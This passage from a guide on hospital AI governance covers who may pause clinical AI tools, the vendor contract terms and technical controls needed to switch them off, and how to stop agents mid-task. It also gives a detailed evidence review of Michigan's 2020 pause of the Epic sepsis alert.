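| Pause across the hospital when the data feed is plainly broken | The IT analyst on call, if none of those three answers within 15 minutes | The clinical owner, deputy or CMIO, within 1 hour | The alert stays paused and the executive on call decides |
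| Keep it paused beyond 72 hours | The chair of the governance committee | The full committee, at a meeting within 14 days | The chief medical officer decides |
| Restart it | The clinical owner and the model owner together, after tests | The committee chair, before restart, if a patient came to harm or the pause lasted over 72 hours | The alert stays off |
| End its use | The governance committee, by vote | The chief medical officer, within 14 days | The alert stays paused and the chief executive decides |

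Pausing a tool is deliberately easier than restarting it. One person can start a pause, but ending a hospital-wide pause takes at least two. Someone who suspects a fault at night will rarely be sure, and if they had to be certain or get a second signature first, the tool would keep running in the meantime. The short deadlines for confirmation limit the disruption from a mistaken pause. If the charge nurse is wrong, her ward loses its alert for about an hour. The person confirming a pause can also reject it, and the alert then resumes immediately without the tests, since nothing was wrong with it.

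In the table, each time a deadline passes without a response, the alert stays off and the decision moves to someone more senior. Hospitals may disagree about this rule. Turning the alert back on automatically would protect patients from a forgotten pause, which is a serious argument for a tool with evidence like CONCERN's, but it would also bring back a faulty tool because a doctor missed a phone call. Keeping the alert off works only if wards have a fallback workflow, meaning a way to deliver care without the tool, and start it as soon as the pause begins.

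Under these rules, the night with the changed blood units would go differently. After the first few alerts on healthy patients, the nurses tell the charge nurse, who pauses the alert on the ward at 2.10 and rings the deputy owner. The deputy asks the IT analyst, who finds the laboratory update, whether anything changed that evening. Since every ward gets results from the same laboratory, the deputy pauses the alert across the hospital at 2.35, and the wards go back to screening for sepsis by hand. The CMIO has until 6.35 to confirm the pause, confirms it at 3.00, and asks the analyst which other models use that blood result. A named person with the authority to call the vendor does so. In the morning the laboratory corrects the units, and the two owners test the alert before they turn it back on.

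The hospital also has to promise in writing not to punish anyone who pauses a tool in good faith. A charge nurse who expects a reprimand for a mistaken pause will keep dismissing alerts one at a time, even if the table lists her as someone who may pause the tool.

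## Contract terms and technical controls needed to switch a tool off

A charge nurse may have written permission to pause the sepsis alert but no way to do it, for example if only the vendor's support desk can disable the model and the desk doesn't open until eight. The analyst may be able to hide the alert in a minute, but doing so would breach the hospital's contract with the vendor if the contract requires the tool to cover every adult ward for three years.

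A hospital has the most leverage over both problems before it signs the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of hospitals, insurers, device makers and health IT companies, published a set of model clauses in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (April 2026). The guide gives sample wording for 17 areas, with many of the numbers in brackets for the parties to negotiate. Its contributors included staff from Stanford Children's Health and the device makers Philips and Boston Scientific, so the wording is probably close to what a vendor would accept. However, the guide is mainly about cybersecurity, and it is much stronger on data and software updates than on stopping a tool that gives bad advice.

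### Pausing the tool and paying for the pause

The sample contract doesn't give the hospital a right to suspend use without penalty, which is the clause it needs most at night. Elsewhere in the guide, the Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to suspend an AI system if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of running it. The closest right in the contract applies only after a serious incident, when the hospital may keep affected systems isolated until it is satisfied that they are safe. That right doesn't clearly cover an overnight pause when staff don't yet know whether there has been an incident.

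Under weak wording, the hospital can only request a suspension through the vendor's support process, so the deputy clinical owner has to wait while a support agent decides how urgent the problem is. Strong wording allows the hospital to stop using all or any part of the tool immediately, without the vendor's consent, whenever it has a good-faith concern about patient safety. It also states that doing so does not breach the contract, including any minimum-use commitment. Without the words "any part", the hospital may have to choose between keeping the whole platform and shutting it all down. If the contract requires evidence of a defect rather than a good-faith concern, the hospital has to investigate before it can pause the tool.

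The sample contract also has no clause on fees during a pause. It guarantees 99.9% uptime each month, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, with a 5% credit for every 0.1 percentage points of shortfall. If the credit is a share of the monthly fee, about 15 hours of downtime would cancel the whole fee. The same clause sets a minimum accuracy for the model, but the credits depend only on uptime, so the vendor could still earn the full fee for a sepsis alert that fires on healthy patients. If the hospital pauses the tool itself, the vendor can fairly argue that the service was available throughout.

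Vendors reasonably worry that a customer with a budget problem might claim a safety concern as an excuse to stop paying. A contract can address this by separating the right to pause the tool from the question of who pays. The hospital can pause freely, fees stop after about a day, and once both sides know what the fault was, whoever caused it bears the cost. In the example with the changed blood units, the hospital caused the fault, so it would owe the fees, but it would still have been right to pause. If the hospital instead has to keep paying through a pause caused by the vendor's update, its managers have a reason to want the tool back on before it is ready.

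### Knowing what changed and what the tool did

If a contract merely allows the vendor to update the service "from time to time", the hospital may be unable to tell what changed when a tool starts to misbehave. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample terms are much stronger. They require the vendor to send detailed release notes 30 days before a planned update and to install the update in a test environment first. The hospital can delay or reject an update that fails its checks, and the vendor must help roll back any update that causes trouble. Joyce and colleagues also want vendors to highlight any version change that could affect patient safety. With those notes, an analyst can quickly see whether the vendor had planned an update for the night the tool began to misbehave.

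The right to reject an update is less useful for a cloud service, because the vendor may run one version for all its customers. In that case, a hospital that rejects the new version has to leave the tool off. If the tool relies on another company's language model, a strong clause also requires the vendor to pass on any notice that the model will change or be withdrawn.

Updates can undo a pause. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates may reset security settings to their defaults. A hospital that has hidden an alert or removed a group of users' access should check after each update that the change is still in place.

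After pausing a tool, the hospital has to find out which patients got a wrong score. If the contract only gives access to records through a general audit right, this may take weeks to start, since the sample audit clause requires 30 days' notice. The sample incident clause is better because it obliges the vendor to provide system logs and forensic support. A running copy of the logs on the hospital's own storage is better still. If it shows the time, patient, input values, model version and output for every score, an analyst can list the affected patients the same night without asking the vendor.

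The logs may also matter in court. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, argues that an AI framework from the American Medical Association shifts liability to health systems, which will need logs of who accessed which data in order to defend themselves. Balonis is the security chief at Kiteworks, a data security company, so has an interest in hospitals believing this. Keeping such logs is still sound advice, at least for a hospital that might have to show when it learned of a fault and what it did next.

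The sample contract is inconsistent about how soon the vendor must report a fault. One clause gives the vendor two hours to report critical model failures and 24 hours to report other incidents and anomalies. Another allows 48 hours to report that performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount. A sepsis model that has begun to flag normal blood results fits either description, and a vendor under pressure will naturally choose the longer deadline. The contract should state that the shorter deadline applies whenever patients could be affected.

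### When the vendor stops the service or the hospital leaves

Software contracts commonly let a vendor suspend a customer's service, for example over a security threat or an unpaid bill. The sample contract doesn't cover this. If the vendor can suspend service at its own discretion and without notice, a ward may lose its sepsis alert without realising, because the alert is also silent when no patient triggers it.

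A strong clause lets the vendor switch the tool off only for reasons of safety, security or law. The vendor must phone a named person at the hospital first, or within minutes of the shutdown if it is too urgent to wait, and staff must see a message that the tool is off. The clause also bars the vendor from cutting off a clinical tool over a payment dispute without long notice. The hospital should also want the contract to require a vendor that learns from one hospital that its model is dangerous to tell all the others within hours, so that each can decide whether to pause it.

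Ending the contract is slower. Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample, either side may leave for any reason on 90 days' notice, or on 30 days' notice if the other has broken the contract and not put it right. Those periods are acceptable if the hospital has the right to pause the tool in the meantime. The bigger problem is that a tool can be unsafe even if the vendor hasn't broken the contract. A model might meet its promised accuracy on the vendor's test data but do badly on the hospital's patients. Stronger wording would let the hospital leave at once, with a refund of prepaid fees, if the tool contributed to serious harm, if its manufacturer recalled it, or if it had been paused for 60 days without a tested fix.

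Hospitals also drop tools for more ordinary reasons. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports on tools that patients ignored or that became redundant when the health record company Epic offered something similar. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall-prevention cameras at Renown. This is a good argument for keeping the right to end a contract without giving a reason, which also spares a hospital from having to prove that a tool is dangerous.

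Under the sample contract, a departing hospital gets up to 40 hours of help from the vendor and gets its data back within 30 days in a usable format. Forty hours would be enough to export the data and answer questions, but not to test a replacement sepsis model on local patients. Under a weaker contract, the hospital pays the vendor's daily rate for any help.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that the vendor destroy the hospital's data on termination, including backups and logs. This protects privacy, but after a safety incident those logs are evidence. The contract's transition clause should therefore bar the vendor from destroying any data until the hospital has confirmed in writing that it holds a complete copy.

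### Indemnity and the dispute over who is responsible

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a third party's claim, such as one by an injured patient. In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample, the vendor covers claims arising from the AI's outputs if the hospital used the tool properly, and the hospital covers claims arising from misuse contrary to the documentation and training. After an injury, the two sides will argue about what counts as proper use. If an analyst raised the threshold to stop a flood of false alerts and the model then missed a patient, the vendor would say that the hospital had departed from the documentation. A strong indemnity clause states that pausing the tool in good faith never counts as misuse. That protection is also a reason for analysts to pause a faulty tool rather than change its settings.

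Contracts usually cap the vendor's liability. In its commentary, the council advises both sides not to cap damages inappropriately for patient harm caused by AI, but its sample clause doesn't include patient harm among the exceptions to the cap. The exceptions are breaches of confidentiality or data security, infringement of intellectual property, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law. A hospital that copied the clause unedited could recover without limit for a leaked record, but only up to the cap for a death caused by the vendor's ordinary negligence. Hospitals should add injury and death to the exceptions, or negotiate a separate, higher cap backed by insurance.

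Provider groups took the same argument to the FDA in October 2026, lobbying the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argued that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This argument has considerable merit. Hospitals rarely know what data a model learned from, and a small hospital may employ nobody who could judge it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists one-sided contracts that push risk onto hospitals among the sector's main problems.

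Vendors point to local configuration and use. The hospital chooses the alert threshold, connects the data, decides which wards see the output and trains the staff, and the vendor may see none of this. The changed blood units support the vendors' argument, because the vendor did not make the change and the model did exactly what its makers built it to do with the numbers it received. A hospital could answer that a well-designed model would have rejected implausible values.

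Both sides are right about different faults, so it seems fairest to hold each responsible for what it controls. The vendor controls the model, its updates and its suppliers, while the hospital controls the data feeds, the settings and where the tool is used. The provider groups' case is strongest for generative tools, because a hospital has fewer settings to get wrong and the model can change without the hospital doing anything. Responsibility also has to continue after launch, which informatics chiefs at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins discuss in *‘AI is a living organism’* (Dyrda, 2026). If the FDA sided with the providers, its decision would cover only medical devices, so a hospital would still need its own contract terms for most note-writing software.

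### Six ways to stop a tool

Even with a good contract, staff on duty at night need to know which setting to change. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a graduated response, in which staff first slow the tool down, then restrict its inputs and outputs, then remove some of its capabilities, and finally shut it down. That suits chatbots and agents, but for a hospital's whole range of tools, a list of the places where someone can cut the connection between the model and the patient is more useful. The table lists these places from narrowest to widest, with rough time estimates for a hospital that has prepared and practised each step.

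| Control | Who operates it | What else it may break | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one alert | Health record analyst | Little | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Revoke a user group's access | Staff who manage accounts | Other functions tied to the same role | 5 to 15 minutes, longer for people already logged in |
| Cut the data feed | Engineer who runs the links between systems | Every other tool on that feed | 5 to 30 minutes |
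| Disable the model | Hospital data team, or the company that hosts the model | Every screen, rule and report that uses the score | Minutes in-house, an hour or more through a vendor |
| Block the service at the network | Security team | Other services at the same address | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Vendor-wide shutdown | Vendor | Care at every other hospital that uses the tool | Hours, and the hospital can only ask |

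Hiding an alert leaves the model running, which lets investigators keep comparing its scores with patient outcomes. But the same score may also trigger a text message or move a patient up a worklist, and hiding the alert may not stop either. The analyst therefore needs a list of everywhere the score goes.

Revoking access works well for tools that people open themselves, such as a note-writing assistant, but is much less effective for tools that run automatically.

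Cutting the data feed can be the most dangerous way to switch a tool off, because some models keep running without it. They may go on scoring patients from the last values they received, or treat a missing result as normal, and then show a reassuring score for someone who is getting worse. The Health Sector Coordinating Council includes the handling of missing data in its list of tests before launch. A hospital that plans to use the feed as a switch should run that test with the whole feed cut.

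If a vendor hosts the model, how quickly it can be disabled depends on the support agreement. The sample contract requires the vendor to respond to critical problems within one hour, but the vendor could meet that deadline without fixing the problem. A hospital that relies on the vendor to disable a model should therefore ask for a deadline for disabling it or, preferably, a way to disable it itself.

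A network block stops hospital computers from reaching an outside service. The council describes filters that can deny a whole category of AI services by default. A block is quick and doesn't need the vendor's help, but if the vendor runs its imaging and note-writing products from the same address, the hospital will lose access to both.

Staff should generally use the narrowest control they are sure will stop the harm, and a wider one if they aren't sure. In the example with the blood units, cutting the laboratory feed would stop both the sepsis alert and the kidney-injury model that shares the faulty result, but it would also cut off hundreds of correct results that other tools use. Hiding the two alerts would stop the harm with less damage.

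### AI features inside the health record

A growing share of clinical AI arrives as a feature of software the hospital already has. Becker's Hospital Review reports that health systems increasingly encounter, deploy and build AI in the health record. Such a feature may have no contract, price or named owner of its own. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that many organisations discover only during an inventory that their record system has activated AI decision support, or that an update has added AI to a medical device.

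Some of the controls in the table don't work for AI features built into a record system. If the summary feature starts listing allergies that patients don't have, the hospital can't block the whole record system at the network. It needs a separate switch for each AI function, and it needs to know that the switch turns off only that function. A strong contract requires new AI features to stay off until the hospital turns them on, and lets the hospital turn off each one without losing the rest of the software or paying more. Under a weak contract, the record company can add AI features as part of the ordinary service.

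UNMC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026), which covers the University of Nebraska Medical Center and its hospital partner Nebraska Medicine, governs AI inside approved platforms the same way as other AI. A new model or a material change in a feature's purpose, data or autonomy may require another review. The oversight committee can decide to suspend a system temporarily, but other bodies carry out the decision, so they need to know where to switch the system off. Joyce and colleagues recommend an internal technology owner even for tools that a vendor supplies, and some health systems appoint someone from IT. That person could record where each AI feature is switched off and test the switch after each update.

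### Stopping an agent in mid-task

Stopping an agent partway through a task can harm a patient. Suppose an agent is rescheduling a follow-up visit, and an analyst revokes its account after it has cancelled the old appointment but before it has booked the new one. The patient now has no appointment, and no one's screen shows that one is missing. The same gap could be much worse with medication, for example if the agent had stopped one drug but not yet ordered its replacement.

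A hospital needs two ways to stop an agent. In a gentle stop, the agent takes no new tasks but finishes the ones it has begun. In a hard stop, staff close its account at once and accept that some tasks will be half done. A gentle stop is better if the agent is slow or stuck, but a hard stop is better if it is doing the wrong thing, because letting it finish makes matters worse. After a hard stop, staff need a list of every unfinished task and have to complete or reverse each one by hand. They also have to check that the stop has worked, because some systems issue temporary access passes that stay valid for a while after the account is closed.

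The agent needs its own account, because closing an account it shares with other software would stop that software too, and the log would not show which program did what. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a unique identity for each agent, with credentials managed as tightly as those of the most powerful system accounts. It compares an agent with excessive permissions in the health record to a compromised insider. It also advises that AI in healthcare should recommend changes to medication and orders, not carry them out.

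The product leader Chase Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, proposes setting an agent's permissions by the damage it could do and whether anyone could reverse it, instead of by how sensitive its data are. This is a good rule for designing a switch. Staff can rebook an appointment the next morning, but they can't take back a dose already given, so an agent should need a person's approval before any irreversible step.

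UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, uses AI agents for documentation, scheduling, billing and patient flow, but not for orders, according to an article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The agents have full audit logs, strict permissions and an immediate kill switch. New agents start in a shadow-like mode and gain autonomy once they have proved accurate. The American Hospital Association calls autonomy "a dial, not a switch". Moving a suspect agent back to drafting, with a person approving each action, may be safer than removing it in the middle of a shift.

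DHInsights' *When the digital teammate goes rogue* (2026) suggests keeping backups that nobody can alter, so that a hospital can restore data to a point before the AI interfered. These are valuable if an agent has corrupted a database, but they are close to a last resort for a live patient record, because restoring a six-hour-old backup would also erase the genuine notes and orders entered since. It is usually safer to use the log to reverse the agent's entries one at a time.

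### The hospital that blocked an outside tool

Sometimes a hospital has to stop a tool it never bought. OpenEvidence is an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. More than 950,000 US clinicians sent it 271 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026, according to a JAMA study described in ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, restricted access to OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had used it with information from more than 100 patient records. The chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections.

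The reported problem was the handling of patient data, not wrong answers, but the case shows what a hospital can do when clinicians adopt a tool on their own. It can block the service on its network and forbid staff to use it. It lacks most of the controls in the table because it has no alert to hide, no data feed to cut and no model to disable.

Neither measure is complete. DHInsights points out that staff who can't reach a tool on a work computer may use their own devices, and the hospital can't retrieve data they have already entered. A contract would at least require the vendor to delete the data and certify the deletion. The doctors' objections suggest that they valued the tool, and a hospital that blocks a useful tool without offering an approved alternative is likely to push its use onto phones, where the hospital can't monitor it.

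On 4 December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering hospitals free deployment across their record systems (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The company charges no licence or integration fees and will sign a business associate agreement, the contract that US privacy law requires before a supplier handles patient data for a hospital (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). This could be a real improvement for a hospital in Monument's position, which would have a contract and could ask for user groups whose access it can revoke and logs it can read.

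A free tool weakens several of the clauses above. The hospital has no fees to withhold during a pause, and service credits calculated as a percentage of fees are worth nothing. Vendors often cap their liability at the fees the customer has paid, which here would be zero, so a hospital that accepts a free tool should insist on a cap set at a fixed dollar amount. The hospital should also expect far more staff to depend on the tool once it is inside the record, which will make switching it off harder than blocking a website.

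### Designing the switch and practising with it

Some health systems now plan how to switch off a tool before it goes live. Bruce (2026) reports this in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, citing Hasan Ahmad, associate chief medical information officer at Parkview Health in Indiana, and other health IT leaders. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Ahmad had spent years dealing with interruptive alerts in the health record that had nothing to do with AI. An alert is easier to add than to remove, because by the time someone tries to remove it, other things depend on it and nobody remembers who asked for it.

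Designing the off switch first also changes what the hospital buys. If the team has to write down before launch who will turn the tool off and with which control, it will notice if the vendor provides no such control while the hospital can still negotiate for one. If the team finds out after launch, it will have to file a support ticket instead.

A switch that nobody has tested may not work, however. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends tabletop exercises before launch, in which staff talk through an incident, and further exercises that include the vendor. These are inexpensive and good at exposing confusion about roles, but a hospital has to turn a tool off to find out whether the analyst's password has expired or whether the alert still reaches pagers after it has gone from the screen.

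A drill for the sepsis alert could start in a test copy of the record system and then move to one real ward at night. Before it begins, extra staff start screening the ward's patients by hand, so that nobody goes unwatched. An organiser then tells the charge nurse that the alert is firing on healthy patients. The on-call staff don't know the date in advance, and they follow the hospital's ordinary rules on who may order a pause. The organiser should measure:

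1. the time from the nurse's report to an order from someone entitled to give it, including calls that nobody answered;
2. the time from the order to the last alert, checked on the ward's own screens, phones and pagers;
3. anything else that stopped working;
4. the time until the ward's nurses knew that the alert was off and had begun their fallback workflow;
5. whether the logs could produce a complete list of patients scored in the previous six hours, and how long that took;
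6. how long the vendor took to answer, compared with its contract;
7. whether the alert came back correctly on every screen afterwards.

Hospitals are most likely to get the second measure wrong, because an analyst who has changed a setting will naturally report that the tool is off, so someone on the ward has to confirm that it is. For an agent, the organiser should also count the unfinished tasks and how many of them staff found without help.

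A reasonable target for the sepsis alert is 15 minutes from the first report of a problem to the shutdown order, and another five until the alerts stop. Hospitals with few staff at night may need longer, but they should know how long they take. The drill is worth repeating once a year and after any major update, at least once with the first person on the call list told not to answer.

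## Deciding when a fault justifies a pause: the sepsis alert case

A hospital that can stop its sepsis alert in 20 minutes still has to decide whether a fault is serious enough to do so. The changed blood units were an easy case because the analyst found the cause the same night. The University of Michigan's hospital had a harder decision in April 2020, when its alert began firing far more often and nobody knew for certain why. Researchers have since studied that alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, in unusual detail, so we can now check the decision against evidence the hospital didn't have.

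Epic, the health record company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a weighted formula that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital picks its own alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

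### Michigan's decision in April 2020

Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable". The committee then decided to pause the alerts, which stopped between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

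*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, says the committee chose to "decommission" the model. In practice this was a pause, because the original model was producing alerts at Michigan again by November 2024, when a new version replaced it. The hospital also seems to have stopped only the alerts, because Kamran and colleagues later used scores that the model had calculated in routine operation through December 2020.

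The committee knew that nurses were overwhelmed, that the hospital was filling with patients who had a new disease, and that this disease causes fever and other signs of sepsis. The published accounts don't mention any measurement of the model's accuracy at the time. The first independent study of its accuracy at Michigan didn't appear until June 2021. Evidence that other hospitals had seen the same rise followed in November 2021, and the finding that the model's scores often came too late to help followed in 2024.

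### What the alert counts could show

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked whether the nurses' reports matched the number of alerts. They took the model's scores from November 2019 to April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first Covid-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

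| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, total alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, mostly because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. Dividing 1.43 by 0.65 gives 2.2, so each patient was a little over twice as likely to set off an alert on a given day.

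We can't tell from these numbers whether the model was wrong. Part of the rise would have happened even if the model had worked perfectly, because people who come in for planned surgery are fairly healthy, and when they stay at home, the remaining patients are sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, and the share would have risen from 9% to 14%. The empty beds explain at most that much. The rest of the rise, to 21%, must have come from the patients who were in the beds. Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, because many of these patients were extremely ill. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

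The other explanation is *dataset shift*, a change in patients or data that makes a model less accurate than when its makers tested it. Finlayson and colleagues are confident that this happened. They write that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis" and call the alerts spurious. Four months later, Wong and colleagues, who had the counts, say only that dataset shift could have been the cause, and acknowledge that they did not evaluate accuracy. Singh co-wrote both papers. The later, more cautious account is more credible. It probably also matters that one of the first letter's authors worked for Bayesian Health, which sells a competing sepsis monitor.

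Someone has to read patients' charts to tell the two explanations apart. If about the same share of alerted patients have sepsis as before, the patients are sicker, but if the share has dropped, the model is producing more false alarms. This review takes clinicians days, and they didn't have that time in April 2020.

The pause was still reasonable without this answer. Nurses were saying they could no longer respond to the alerts, and even an accurate alert doesn't help a patient if nobody responds to it. Many hospitals had also built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, as Wong and colleagues point out, so a correct alert for a Covid-19 patient might have led staff to the wrong treatment. The best argument against the pause is that exhausted staff on a crowded ward are especially likely to overlook a patient with sepsis. The strength of this argument depends on how many such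 patients the model was finding.

### How well the original model worked

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in June 2021, covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model produced alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

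That leaves 843 correct alerts out of 6,971, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. In all but 183 of the correct cases, clinicians had already started antibiotics promptly. Over the 45 weeks of the study, the model flagged about 153 hospitalisations a week. About 135 of those were patients without sepsis, and about four were patients with sepsis for whom the alert might have changed their treatment. A week's pause in normal times would therefore have put at most about four patients at risk of later treatment, and a good doctor would have caught some of those anyway.

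The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Without accusing Epic of miscalculating, Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already noticed.

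Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the analysis and fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). It also pointed to a study at the University of Colorado's hospitals in which the model beat their existing early warning score. The point about fine-tuning has some merit, but Michigan was using the model on real patients at the threshold the researchers tested, so the 12% figure describes the alerts its nurses were receiving.

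False alarms take up staff time, and they can also make nurses doubt the care they are giving. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, described on a podcast a patient with severe lung disease whose fast heartbeat and shortness of breath set off the sepsis warning two or three times a day. Each time, he said, the nurses wondered whether they were failing the patient.

Kamran and colleagues then tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it. They calculated the AUC three times for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time excluding more of the later scores. With every score up to discharge, it was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it fell to 0.47, slightly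 worse than chance. With only those earliest scores, the model caught one case in five, and only 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that she suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' own suspicions.

All of this comes from one academic hospital, where patients are unusually ill. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with more than 900,000 patients or visits and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. So a small community hospital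 might have been right to keep its alert on in a month when Michigan was right to pause.

The Michigan data behind the 12% already existed in April 2020. If someone had analyzed them the winter before, the committee would have known that it had little to lose by pausing the alert. It would also have known that most alerts had been false alarms long before Covid-19, which was arguably a reason to act sooner. A hospital can judge whether a fault justifies a pause only if it knows how useful the tool was when it worked properly.

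### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

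Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and did better at every site. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the original. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.80–0.90, so clinical suspicion also explains less of its success.

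This is a real improvement, but Michigan benefited least, with the lowest AUC and the lowest positive predictive value of the four systems. The study also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because these patients became septic in their first hour without a blood count, and the model can't score such patients reliably. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could easily be swamped with alerts or miss most of its cases.

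Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, ran the new version in silent mode on 198,494 visits in 2024, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases by the definition the model was trained on, staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients for each case found. The overall AUCs make the model look somewhat better than it is, because two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of these are easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC by the training definition was 0.75.

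Michigan appears to be the only named hospital documented as having switched off the original model over a suspected fault. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* says the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, which is plausible but hard to check. The four systems in Wong and colleagues' study stopped using the original for alerts, beginning with Oregon Health & Science University in August 2023, but they replaced it with the new version, so their wards were never without an alert.

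### Sepsis tools that seem to help patients

Pausing some sepsis alerts could harm patients. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has some of the best results. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a study of more than 590,000 patient visits found that deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. If the alerts caused the whole difference, a pause would lead to about one more death for every 30 prompt responses lost. The alerts probably didn't cause all of it, because a ward that answers alerts quickly is likely to do other things well too.

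*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that patients were 19% less likely to die where a hospital had introduced an alert. In *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*, Jercich mentions a separate study in which Epic's early warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment.

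The University of Pennsylvania built a sepsis algorithm for its own hospitals. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) ran it silently for about six months and then with alerts for eight. Its positive predictive value of 29% was more than twice that of Epic's original model at Michigan. Staff moved patients to intensive care sooner once the alerts were on, but the death rate did not change significantly. An accurate alert therefore doesn't necessarily save lives, and a hospital can't judge from the AUC how much a pause would harm patients.

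This affects how much evidence a hospital should demand before pausing a tool. A few credible complaints are enough to pause a tool like Epic's original. If a tool has supporting evidence like that for TREWS, staff should first look hard for the cause of the problem, unless the alerts are plainly false or have become unmanageable.

### Triggers a hospital can set in advance

A committee should decide before a fault occurs how serious one must be to justify a pause. Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, the committee now meets monthly and can call extra meetings, but the charter sets out no procedure for an emergency stop. Hospitals can agree on trigger levels when a tool goes live. Each measure should have two, one for starting an investigation and one for pausing the tool, because an investigation requires much weaker evidence than a pause.

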